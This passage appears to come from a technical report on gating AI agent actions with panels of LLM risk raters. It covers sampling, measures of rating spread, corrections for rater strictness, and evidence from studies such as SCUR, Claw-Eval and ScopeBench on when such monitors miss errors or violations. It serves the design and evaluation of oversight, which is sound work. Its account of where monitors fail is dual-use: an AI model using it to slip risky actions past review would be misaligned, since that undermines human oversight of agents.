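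|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance, but the larger part of the loss comes from giving up the majority vote, which added 1.2 to 2.5 points. Compared with a single sampled run, switching sampling off lowers performance by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is within the normal variation between runs.

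A gate that uses within-model spread should sample ratings at the same nonzero temperature for every action. The provider's default is a sensible starting point. Raising the temperature above that adds spread to the ratings of all actions, including those where the rater's second choice isn't meaningful.

If the provider reveals token probabilities, a rater that outputs only a label needs just one call, because the probability of "risky" is the share of "risky" ratings that repeated sampling would estimate. This works less well for a rater that reasons first. The reasoning has usually determined the label by the time the rater gives it, so the probability reflects only that line of reasoning and not others the rater might have followed.

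If a rater keeps giving the same rating even with sampling on, more calls to it add little, and the money is better spent on calls to a different model.

### How many ratings to collect

Suppose a rater would call an action risky on a proportion *p* of all possible calls, and the gate makes *n* of them. The share of "risky" ratings that it observes has a standard error, or typical distance from *p*, of

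$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With few ratings this is large. The table uses *p* = 30% for the standard error, then gives the chance that the ratings show no spread at all:

| Ratings | Standard error | No spread, if 30% of calls say "risky" | No spread, if 10% of calls say "risky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 points | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 20 points | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 14 points | 3% | 35% |

Agreement among a few ratings is weak evidence of certainty. A rater that returns "risky" on 63% of calls will still return "safe" three times in a row about 5% of the time. Three unanimous "safe" ratings therefore rule out only "risky" rates above 63% at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 45% after five unanimous ratings and 26% after ten.

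Finding the majority takes fewer calls than estimating the share, except when the rater is nearly divided. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and three votes raised this to about 90%. On the 14 steadier questions, three votes reached 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and on the hardest of them even 50 votes did not reach 95%. The actions for which spread might matter most therefore also need the most calls to measure.

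Three runs are enough to measure a rater's average noise over many actions. When Weng and colleagues doubled their reruns from three to six, the average rate of changed verdicts moved by at most 0.4 percentage points. But a low average noise rate doesn't make three ratings of one command any more precise.

Each repeated call also has to generate a new rating. Some software caches responses and returns the stored one when it receives the same prompt, which would make every rater look perfectly consistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes a check that bypassed such a cache, in which a language model judged 82 pairs twice and gave the same verdict on 71.

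### Spending more calls on unclear actions

Ten ratings for every action would be wasteful if most actions are obvious. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose a method for dividing a fixed number of calls among many items:

1. Rate every item the same number of times.
2. Estimate the variance of each item's ratings, with an allowance for the estimate being too low.
3. Give the next call to the item with the largest variance divided by its number of ratings so far.
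4. Update the estimates and repeat until the calls run out.

If the true variances were known, each action would get calls in proportion to the variance of its ratings. With 50 calls and two actions whose ratings have variances of 4 and 1, the first would get 40 calls and the second 10. Both average ratings would then have the same standard error.

Saha and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 answers, drawing from 30 stored ratings of each, and measured the largest error in any answer's average score. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 when the calls were divided evenly and 0.265 when they were divided adaptively. Dividing 100,000 calls evenly gave an error of 0.291, so the adaptive method did slightly better with half as many calls.

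The method does not transfer directly to a gate. Its opening round used about 20 ratings per answer, more than would be practical for any action at most gates. With a setting that cut this to about 11, the method's advantage over dividing the calls evenly had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls. The method also needs the whole batch of items in advance, while actions reach a gate one at a time.

A shorter opening round would also wrongly exclude more items from further calls. The allowance in step 2 multiplies the observed variance, so an item whose opening ratings all agree has an estimate of zero and gets no more calls while any other item has a positive estimate. This matters little after 20 ratings, but after three it would exclude 37% of the actions that the rater calls risky 30% of the time.

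A gate can use a simpler two-stage version, collecting a few ratings first and more only if they differ. Yagubyan gives similar advice for benchmarks, with 5 to 10 trials for each question and then 20 to 50 for the ambiguous ones. A larger first batch misses fewer unclear actions, so five ratings are considerably safer than three. Drawing the first batch from different models should also help, because the gate can then catch actions that each model rates consistently but differently from the other models. A developer can estimate how many unclear actions the gate still misses by collecting the full number of ratings for a small random sample of the actions whose first ratings agreed.

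The decision to collect more ratings should also depend on whether they could change the gate's decision. Saha and colleagues aim for accurate average scores, so their method would keep sampling ratings for an action rated 6, 8 and 10 for risk. A fourth rating is much less useful for a gate that blocks everything above 5, because all three ratings are already above that threshold.

When choosing the panel, a developer can start with one model from each of several vendors. Shang and colleagues compared all ten possible three-model panels from their five judges. The two most accurate each combined one model from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google. Their test had only 243 samples, so the result supports this choice only as a reasonable default.

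### Cost and delay

For a two-stage gate, the average cost *C* and average delay *D* per action are

$$C = c\,(n_1 + s\,n_2), \qquad D = d_1 + s\,d_2$$

Here *c* is the cost of one call. If the models have different prices, *c* is their average price, weighted by the number of calls to each. The two batches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ ratings, and *s* is the share of actions that need the second batch. If the gate runs the calls in each batch in parallel, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the times taken by the slowest call in each batch.

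Suppose the gate collects three ratings, and then seven more for the 15% of actions on which the three differ. The average is 3 + 0.15 × 7 = 4.05 calls per action. Saha and colleagues put the price of a judgment at $0.01 or less, so rating an action costs at most about $0.04 on average. If the slowest call in each batch takes two seconds, the average delay is 2.3 seconds, but the agent waits four seconds when there is a second batch. For the 720 actions that went to review in OpenAI's illustrative count, the ratings would cost up to about $29, compared with $7 for one call each and $72 for ten.

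The price depends heavily on how much the rater has to read. Shen and colleagues spent $21.50 on GPT-5.5 for 57 full coding trajectories and some repeated passes, or roughly $0.20 per reading. At that price, the same 720 actions would cost about $580. Showing raters a short summary would cost much less, but the summary might leave out the detail that makes an action dangerous.

Making calls in parallel still adds some delay, because the gate has to wait for the slowest call. If 5% of calls take longer than five seconds, about 14% of batches of three will take that long, as will about 40% of batches of ten. Faster models reduce this delay. The decision model described above had a median response time of about 0.2 seconds, so a user would barely notice even several rounds of ratings.

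## Turning a set of ratings into a measure of spread

A gate needs a formula to turn several ratings of an action into a measure of spread. The usual formulas mostly agree on which actions have widely spread ratings. Interpreting the spread is harder, because it partly depends on the average rating and on which models are in the panel. A large value may therefore be weak evidence about the action itself.

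Suppose a rater scores three actions five times each, from 0 for harmless to 100 for catastrophic:

| Proposed action | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Discard unpushed work | 20, 80, 25, 75, 30 | 46 |
| Install a package | 45, 45, 50, 45, 45 | 46 |
| Upload a log that holds a password | 10, 10, 5, 10, 10 | 9 |

Suppose also that the gate treats a rating of 50 or more as a vote that the action is risky. The usual measures then give these values, where *n* is the number of ratings, *x̄* is their mean and *p* is the share of risky votes:

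| Measure | Formula | Discard | Install | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$ | 29.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Range | highest − lowest | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Average pairwise difference | $\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert x_i-x_j\rvert$ | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of risky votes | $p$ | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Vote entropy, in bits | $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0 |

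The upload is dangerous, but no measure gives it more spread than the package install, because the rater makes the same mistake every time.

### Choosing a measure

The range is the easiest measure to explain, but it depends on only two ratings and cannot shrink as more are added. In a two-stage gate, an action with ten ratings will tend to have a larger range than one with three, even if the rater is equally consistent on both. The standard deviation uses every rating, and dividing by *n* − 1 largely corrects for the number of ratings.

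The average pairwise difference is better than the range or standard deviation at distinguishing a divided set of ratings from a set with one outlier. If the ratings for discarding work were 20, 20, 20, 20 and 80, the range would still be 60 and the standard deviation would fall only from 29.0 to 26.8, but the average pairwise difference would fall from 34 to 24. It also doesn't require a mean, so it can be applied to text as well as numbers. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) uses the same kind of average to compare the written justifications of a panel that moderates online comments.

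The choice among these three may not matter much. *Same Text, Different Numbers* found similar results when it replaced the standard deviation with the range in its analysis of which company reports the models disagree on.

The vote share and vote entropy depend on the threshold. A single rating of exactly 50 makes the ratings for the package install look almost as divided as those for discarding work. With the threshold at 55, the entropy for the package install would drop to zero, while the entropy for discarding work would stay at 0.97. However, only these two measures show whether the ratings disagree about the decision. For example, ratings of 55, 75 and 95 have a standard deviation of 20, but all three are on the risky side of the threshold.

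Vote entropy requires ratings to be grouped into a few categories. If it were computed on the raw scores, 20, 25, 30, 75 and 80 would count as five unrelated labels and give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five ratings. The scores 44, 45, 46, 47 and 48 would give the same result, although they are much closer together. For numerical ratings, a reasonable default is to record both the standard deviation and the vote share.

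Small differences in either measure mean little with five ratings. If the ratings were normally distributed, a sample standard deviation of 2.2 would be compatible with a true value from about 1.3 to 6.4. It is useful to compare the spread with the rater's usual noise. In Yagubyan's test of models scoring answers, repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, or roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale. By that standard, the spread for discarding work is large and the spread for installing a package is unremarkable.

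### Yes-or-no ratings

If each rating is only yes or no, spread adds nothing to the vote share. Count "risky" as 1 and "safe" as 0, so that the mean is the share *p* of risky votes. A share *p* of the votes is then at a distance of 1 − *p* from the mean, and the rest are at a distance of *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

The variance therefore depends on *p* alone. If the number of votes is fixed, so do the standard deviation, the vote entropy and the average pairwise difference. All four increase as *p* approaches 50%, so they rank actions in the same order. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* makes the same point about vote entropy and the size of the majority.

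Spread holds less information than the share of "risky" votes, because it doesn't show which way most votes went. One risky vote out of five and four out of five both have a variance of 0.16. Escalating when the variance exceeds 0.2 is the same as escalating when between 28% and 72% of the votes are "risky". A developer might as well set those two limits directly, since they then don't have to be symmetrical around 50%.

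A panel can provide information beyond its vote count. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* compared cases only with others in which the same judges had voted the same way. Vote entropy is constant within each such group, so its AUROC for detecting wrong majority verdicts was exactly 0.5. The judges' average uncertainty, taken from their token probabilities, reached 0.62. A combined score reached 0.69. It added how far each judge departed from what the rest of the panel predicted, and how much verdicts changed when the researchers altered the answer order or the grading instructions. The panels judged answers rather than agent actions, but the vote count has the same limit in both settings. A developer who wants a more informative measure of spread could ask for finer ratings or keep the token probabilities.

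### Ratings near the middle have more room to differ

A finer scale has a related problem. Suppose ratings must lie between *a* and *b*. For any rating *x*, neither *b* − *x* nor *x* − *a* can be negative, so

$$(b-x)(x-a)\ge 0$$

Multiplying this out and averaging over all the ratings, whose mean is *m*, gives

$$\text{average of } x^2\le (a+b)m-ab$$

The variance is the average of *x*² minus *m*². Subtracting *m*² from both sides therefore gives

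$$\text{variance}\le (m-a)(b-m)$$

The variance reaches this limit only when every rating is at one end of the scale or the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation is 50 for a mean of 50, 30 for a mean of 10 or 90, and about 22 for a mean of 5 or 95. (These figures divide by *n* instead of *n* − 1.)

The effect is large in the example. Five ratings that average 9 are most spread out when they are 45, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a sample standard deviation of about 20. The ratings for uploading the log therefore could not have reached the spread of 29 found for discarding work, however unsure the rater was. For this reason alone, a gate that escalates the actions with the most spread will tend to pick those with average ratings near the middle of the scale.

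One possible correction is to divide the variance by the largest variance possible at the same mean. This gives 0.27 for discarding work, 0.002 for installing the package and 0.005 for uploading the log. For yes-or-no ratings the result is always 1 unless the vote is unanimous, because the mean determines their spread. But the ratio exaggerates small disagreements near the ends of the scale, where the largest possible variance is small. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 score 0.04, about 25 times as much as the package install. It is safer to keep the ordinary standard deviation and check what information it adds beyond the mean.

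### Testing whether spread adds anything to the mean

A good AUROC for predicting errors is not enough to justify using spread. Misjudged actions probably tend to have mean ratings near the gate's threshold, and if the threshold is near the middle of the scale, the ratings for those actions also have the most room to vary. Spread would then predict errors even if the mean predicted them equally well.

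The most direct test is to compare actions with the same mean. Discarding work and installing a package both average 46, so a difference in how often such pairs are misjudged cannot come from the mean. With a trusted sample, a developer can group actions whose means lie within, say, five points of each other, and calculate the AUROC of spread inside each group. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* combines its groups with a weighted average that works here too:

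$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}}=\frac{\sum_g n_g^{+}\,n_g^{-}\,\text{AUROC}_g}{\sum_g n_g^{+}\,n_g^{-}}$$

Here $n_g^{+}$ and $n_g^{-}$ are the numbers of misjudged and correctly judged actions in group *g*. Suppose one group has 2 misjudged and 8 correctly judged actions and an AUROC of 0.75, while another has 5 and 10 and an AUROC of 0.60. Their weights are 2 × 8 = 16 and 5 × 10 = 50, so the matched AUROC is 0.64. A value near 0.5 would mean that spread adds little or no information beyond the mean.

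Groups without any errors have a weight of zero, so matching wastes much of a small sample. The alternative is a logistic regression that includes both quantities:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{misjudged})}{1-P(\text{misjudged})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\lvert m-t\rvert+\beta_2 s$$

In this formula, *m* is the mean rating, *t* is the threshold and *s* is the spread. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how spread relates to errors among actions whose means are equally far from the threshold. The formula uses the distance |*m* − *t*| because, if errors peak near the threshold, a linear term in *m* cannot represent the peak and the regression will wrongly attribute it to spread. The mean is a more natural term for predicting which actions are dangerous, because danger should rise steadily with the rating.

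The developer should then fit the regression with and without *s* and compare the two versions' predictions on actions not used to fit either. If both predict equally well, the developer can leave spread out of the gate.

### Separating within-model from cross-model spread

When several models rate an action, the total variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\sum_k w_k v_k+\sum_k w_k(m_k-m)^2$$

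Here *w*ₖ is the share of the ratings that come from model *k*, *v*ₖ and *m*ₖ are the variance and mean of that model's ratings, and *m* is the mean of all the ratings. The first sum is the within-model part and the second is the cross-model part. All the variances divide by *n* rather than *n* − 1, because otherwise the two parts would not add up exactly to the total variance.

Suppose that the ratings in the example came from two models taking turns, so that model A gave the first, third and fifth:

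| Action | Model A | Model B | Within-model | Cross-model | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 20, 25, 30 | 80, 75 | 12.5 | 661.5 | 674 |
| Install | 45, 50, 45 | 45, 45 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Upload | 10, 5, 10 | 10, 10 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4 |

The ratings for discarding work looked erratic when treated as coming from one rater. Separating them by model shows that each model rates consistently but the two give different ratings, and this difference accounts for 98% of the variance.

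Part of the cross-model variance is again noise. For the package install, noise alone should produce a variance of about 1.1, so the observed 0.7 is no evidence that the models differ. For discarding work, noise should account for about 4 of the observed 661.5.

For votes, entropy divides in a similar way. In Wawer and Chudziak's notation, simplified here,

$$H(\bar{p})=\overline{H(p_k)}+I$$

The left side is the entropy of the panel's average vote probability. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual raters, and *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing which rater voted helps predict the vote. For the earlier pair of raters that flag an action on 10% and 90% of calls, the total entropy is 1 bit and each rater's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. For the pair that both flag it half the time, the total and each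 rater's own entropy are all 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

This formula has the same form as Lail's equation for human labels, but its terms mean something different. The average entropy is usually called aleatoric and the mutual information epistemic, as if better models would remove all disagreement between raters. Wawer and Chudziak object that raters may also disagree because of competing values, missing context or sensitivity to the prompt, and the formula cannot distinguish these causes because it uses only the votes.

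### How large the two parts are in practice

Numerical scores, like the safety verdicts described earlier, usually vary more between models than within one. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judges was two to four times the standard deviation between repeated runs of one judge. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of the same judge, and that the two were statistically independent. If these findings also hold for risk ratings, the actions that one model rates inconsistently are not especially likely to be the ones that different models rate differently. A single standard deviation over all the ratings would then mostly measure the spread between models and obscure the spread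 within each model.

Two larger studies also separate out strictness, the tendency of a model to score high or low on everything. *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each. *Same Text, Different Numbers* had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls once each on 13 measures, such as sentiment and climate risk:

| Source of variance | Essays | Earnings calls |
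|---|---|---|
| Differences between texts that the models agree on | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| Some models being stricter on everything | 16.7% | 33.4% |
| Models reacting differently to particular texts | 15.3% | 32.2%, including any noise |
| One model varying between repeats | 7.8% | not measured separately |

The first row measures differences between texts, so it isn't part of the spread. The other rows make up the spread of scores for a single text. Strictness accounts for about 42% of that spread for the essays and half for the earnings calls, and this portion gives no information about the particular text.

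### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

A model that rates every action 20 points higher than another adds to the cross-model spread of every action. If that were the only effect, the ranking of actions by spread would survive and only a fixed cutoff would be wrong. But a constant difference can also hide disagreement. Suppose that model B in the example has rated past actions an average of 20 points higher than model A:

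| Action | B's mean minus A's | After subtracting B's usual 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Install | −1.7 | −21.7 |
| Upload | 1.7 | −18.3 |

B's rating of 45 for the package install is surprisingly low, since the models' usual rating patterns predict about 67. Raw spread would still rank this action among the least disputed, because the models' ratings are close together.

The basic correction has three steps:

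1. Have every rater score the same set of past actions.
2. Calculate each rater's offset, which is its mean rating minus the mean of the whole panel.
3. Subtract the offset from each new rating before measuring spread.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) estimates offsets in this way for five models that judged each other's answers. The offsets depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on general conversation but one of the harshest on mental-health support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own mental-health sessions above the panel average and every other model's sessions below it. A developer should therefore estimate offsets separately for different kinds of action, such as shell commands and emails, and check whether a rater is more lenient towards an agent built on the same model.

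Offsets also change when the provider updates a model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five version changes shifted strictness, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Rescoring 20 fixed essays was usually enough to detect each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

This correction needs no human labels, because spread depends only on how the raters compare with one another. Correcting the average rating does require human labels, because if the whole panel is too strict, adjusting each rater to the panel mean leaves that error in place. In the essay test, 11 of the 12 judges scored below the human reference. Correcting each judge against 100 human-scored essays reduced its typical error from 191 points to 160, and using only ten essays reduced it to 167. The remaining error came largely from disagreement about particular essays, which a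 constant offset cannot remove.

### When the offset is not constant

The corrected figure for uploading the log is less reliable than the one for the package install. Both models rated the upload close to 0, where there is little room for a 20-point difference, so B's usual offset is probably smaller there. Subtracting the full 20 points may therefore show disagreement where there is none.

*LLM Judges as Raters* found that, on two of four sets of real English essays, all 11 judges tested were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. The study used one human marker's scores to sort the essays by quality and another's to measure the judges' strictness, to rule out a statistical artefact.

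Standardising the ratings can correct for a rater that uses a narrower or wider part of the scale. It subtracts the rater's mean from each rating and divides the result by the standard deviation of that rater's scores across many actions. *Same Text, Different Numbers* does this before calculating the spread between models. If a rater gives nearly everything the same score, its standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns an ordinary score into an outlier of 20 to 40 standard deviations. The researchers limited extreme scores to prevent this, and excluded two models from the political-risk measure because both had scored more than 99% of the calls as exactly zero.

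A gate could easily have the same problem, since most agent actions are harmless and a sensible rater will give most of them a low score. Excluding that rater would be a mistake, because its rare high score may be the warning the gate is meant to catch. Subtracting the offset without rescaling the scores is probably better for such raters.

### Labels are not numbers

Many gates use labels such as low, medium and high instead of scores. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high. Suppose one action receives two lows and three mediums, and another receives four mediums and one high. With these codes, the first action has the larger standard deviation, 0.55 against 0.45. If high is instead coded as 10 because it means irreversible harm, the second action has the larger standard deviation, 3.6 against 0.55.

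Vote entropy doesn't require assigning numbers to the ratings, but it also ignores their order. A panel split evenly between low and medium has the same entropy as one split evenly between low and high.

Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate the steps from the data. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one for models that grade summaries. Without its term for the different aspects of quality, the equation is

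$$\log\frac{P(\text{label }c+1)}{P(\text{label }c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\tau_c$$

For risk ratings, *θ*ᵢ would be the underlying risk of action *i*, *ρ*ᵣ the leniency of rater *r*, and *τ*_c_ the position of the boundary between two neighbouring labels. The boundaries need not be evenly spaced. If an action has a risk of 0.5 and the boundary between medium and high is also at 0.5, a rater with a leniency of 0 is equally likely to choose either label. A rater with a leniency of −1 is about 2.7 times as likely to choose high as medium. These two raters will often disagree, but the model accounts for this through their difference in leniency. A rating far from what the model predicts for that rater indicates a dispute about the action.

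*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same approach to hate-speech ratings and treats a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept being measured, rather than as a reason to adjust the model. The method needs the same raters to score many actions. Zhu and colleagues kept a simpler model that treats scores as ordinary numbers. They argue that this is reasonable when the scale is wide compared with the differences between scores, but that argument is weak for a scale with three labels.

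For most gates, it is practical to count the votes on each side of the label where the decision changes. A developer who also wants a standard deviation can calculate it under two plausible ways of numbering the labels and distrust any ranking that differs between them. Scores from 0 to 100 need the same check, because a model's step from 5 to 15 may not represent the same increase in danger as its step from 45 to 55.

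## Whether actions with widely spread ratings are misjudged, dangerous or contested

No published study appears to have collected several risk ratings for each proposed agent action, measured their spread and compared it with trusted labels, so the evidence comes from related tasks. When panels of models judge answers, spread is a weak to moderate sign that the majority verdict is wrong. When models judge online comments, some forms of spread are a moderate sign that people disagree about them. Almost no evidence exists on whether spread rises with danger, and there are good reasons to expect that it often doesn't.

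Some developers use the rule anyway. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, sends a run to a human reviewer when its judges reach materially different outcomes, but this doesn't test the rule.

### The nearest test on agent runs

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles refund requests correctly. A program then inserted a single fault into each of 300 runs and left another 100 clean, so every label is exact. A small Qwen model checked every step of each run for mistakes three times at temperature 0.7, and the majority verdict counted.

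A majority vote of the three readings caught 84.3% of the faults, slightly fewer than the 85.7% that the same model caught in one reading at temperature 0. Of the 47 faults that the majority missed, 42 were invented promises in the agent's reply to the customer. In 32 of those 42 runs, none of the three readings flagged anything, so a gate that escalated every split vote would have caught at most 10 of the 42.

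The vote share was also a worse confidence score than the confidence the model stated in its single reading. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.084 for the vote share and 0.033 for the stated confidence. With three votes, however, the score is crude, because the majority share can only be two thirds or one. The test also differs from deciding whether an action needs human review, because the judge read finished runs and looked for procedural mistakes, not for risk.

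### How well vote entropy detects wrong verdicts

The largest test of spread as an error signal is *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, which covers five benchmarks. On each, a panel of 5 to 17 models chose between two options by majority vote, and the researchers compared the verdict with a reference label. They ranked the cases by vote entropy and by a combined score called SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk). The last two columns of the table below give the error rate among the half of cases ranked least likely to be wrong by each score.

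| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | AUROC, vote entropy | AUROC, SCUR | Errors in safest half, vote entropy | Errors in safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23.0% | 0.744 | 0.794 | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19.4% | 0.667 | 0.732 | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (preferred answers) | 17 | 34.3% | 0.625 | 0.696 | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37.1% | 0.585 | 0.654 | 31.1% | 23.8% |
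| LLMEval² (preferred answers) | 5 | 21.0% | 0.523 | 0.632 | 19.7% | 16.0% |

Vote entropy was useful on MMLU, where keeping only the half of cases with the most agreement cut the error rate from 23.0% to 9.8%. On LLMEval² it was close to guessing, but that result is very noisy because each trial tested only 40 cases.

A larger panel gives finer vote counts, which may help, but panel size can't fully explain the results, because vote entropy did better with 6 judges on HaluEval than with 17 on Chatbot Arena. A more likely reason is that MMLU has an answer key, while Chatbot Arena's reference labels are human preferences. Some of the panel's "errors" on Chatbot Arena are probably contested cases where another person would have agreed with the panel.

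Vote entropy has an average AUROC of about 0.63 across the five benchmarks. The entropy of the judges' averaged token probabilities has an AUROC of 0.67, and SCUR has 0.70. Averaging token probabilities is much simpler than SCUR and gives more than half of its improvement over vote entropy, but it only works if the provider reveals those probabilities.

### The three signals in SCUR

SCUR starts by predicting how each judge should respond to each case. In the notation of a gate, let *p* be the probability that judge *j* gives to "risky" for action *i* under condition *c*, where a condition is a particular version of the prompt. The model is

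$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}}=a_jq_i+b_j+\delta_c+\kappa_{jc}+\text{noise}$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the panel's shared leaning on the action, *a*ⱼ is how strongly the judge responds to that leaning, and *b*ⱼ is the judge's general tendency to answer "risky". The terms *δ* and *κ* are the effects of changing the prompt, on all judges and on this judge in particular. To predict one judge's answer, the method estimates *q*ᵢ from the other judges only. It then computes three signals:

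1. **Ambiguity** is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is highest when the panel as a whole leans neither way.
2. **Mismatch** is the cross-entropy between each judge's actual probability and the prediction. If a judge says 90% and the other judges imply 90%, the value is 0.33. If the others imply 20%, it rises to 1.47.
3. **Sensitivity** is how far the fitted prompt effects would move the probabilities for this case. The prompt changes were swapping the order of the answers and using a stricter or more evidence-based set of instructions.

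The method converts each signal to a percentile, *z*, by comparing it with a reference set of unlabelled cases, and combines the three:

$$\text{SCUR}=1-\sqrt[3]{(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)}$$

The subscripts stand for ambiguity, mismatch and sensitivity, in that order. In one LLMBar case, three of the five judges chose the wrong answer and outvoted the other two. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a SCUR of 0.79. No single signal was extreme, but all three were fairly high.

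One extreme signal can also be enough to produce a high SCUR score. In a Chatbot Arena case, every judge chose the same wrong answer, so vote entropy was zero. Ambiguity and mismatch were unremarkable, but sensitivity was at the top of the reference set, and SCUR was 0.967.

Among cases where at least 80% of the judges agreed, SCUR ranked errors better than the four alternatives on all five benchmarks, but its advantage was uneven. In a related test on cases where the panel's average confidence was at least 80%, SCUR reached an AUROC of 0.676 on Chatbot Arena, versus 0.596 for the best alternative, but only 0.539 on LLMBar.

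A gate could accept the cases with the lowest SCUR and send the rest to a person. Accepting the lowest 80% raised accuracy among the accepted cases by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and accepting only the lowest half raised it by 12.2 points. These figures are averaged over five benchmarks and five ways of combining the votes. SCUR needs no human labels, but it does need token probabilities. On the two smallest benchmarks, it also needed 30 judgments per case, from five judges under six conditions. Nobody has tried it on agent actions, where the developer would have to replace the answer swap with changes that suit a risk prompt, such as moving the exceptions in a policy to the front.

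### When two evaluators of an agent disagree

There is some evidence on disagreement about real agent behaviour, but it comes from comparing two different kinds of evaluator. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded agents on office tasks with a pipeline that combines a language model with fixed rules, server logs and a snapshot of the final state. They then gave another language model judge the full transcript and the grading code, but not the logs or the snapshot. Over more than 2,000 runs, this judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the pipeline found, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from technical errors.

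Two doctoral students reviewed those 27 missed cases without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the fuller pipeline in all 12 safety cases and in 13 of the 15 others. They also reviewed 100 cases on which the two systems agreed, and overturned the shared verdict in five. The language model judge was therefore wrong in nearly all of these disagreements and in about 5% of the cases where the systems agreed.

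We shouldn't expect the same from a panel of similar raters. In every disagreement reviewed, the pipeline had flagged something that the judge passed, and the pipeline's safety rules are deterministic. For example, if an agent may only email people on a given list, a program can check the recipient correctly every time. Even with the server logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and added two false alarms, so it had apparently failed to apply the rules reliably. When a fixed rule and a risk rating disagree about something the rule can settle, the gate should usually follow the rule without requesting human review.

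### Why spread need not rise with danger

Risk ratings for a command to wipe the production database can have as little spread as those for a harmless file read, because raters agree that the first is dangerous and the second is safe. We should expect the widest spread for actions of intermediate risk, where ratings also have the most room to differ.

Suppose a panel gives these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

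| Proposed action | Dangerous | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the production database | Yes | 96 | 2 |
| Email a password file to a stranger | Yes | 90 | 4 |
| Overwrite a branch that others use | Yes | 55 | 28 |
| Clear a scratch folder named "prod-backup" | No | 50 | 30 |
| Run the test suite | No | 6 | 3 |
| Read a file | No | 2 | 1 |

The mean ranks every dangerous action above every harmless one, so its AUROC for danger is 1. The standard deviation ranks five of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.56. It still picks out the two actions near the middle that a person might want to check, but it gives almost no indication of which one is dangerous.

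Among actions with low mean ratings, a wide spread probably does indicate danger. Most actions at a gate are harmless and get mostly low ratings, so when ratings differ, it's usually because at least one rater gave a high one. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 60 have a mean of only 16 but a standard deviation of about 25, so the spread may indicate danger that the mean does not. The highest single rating would give much the same information, and a developer should compare the two before preferring spread.

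No study among those found here relates the spread of risk ratings to the true severity of an action. The closest data concern disagreement among people. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents that probe web applications for security flaws stay within the agreed boundaries. Five annotators separately marked the out-of-scope tool calls in 100 runs, and a run counts as a violation if most of them marked at least one call. There were 74 violations and 26 runs within scope:

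| Majority verdict | All five agreed | Annotators split | Share split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 57 | 17 | 23% |
| Within scope | 11 | 15 | 58% |

Annotators disagreed much more often on acceptable runs than on those with violations. Using their disagreement to detect violations would give an AUROC of only 0.33, which is worse than guessing. This is partly due to the labelling rule, since one strict annotator who objects to one call in a long run is enough to break unanimity. A run can also cross a boundary without causing serious harm. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat disagreement as a sign of danger.

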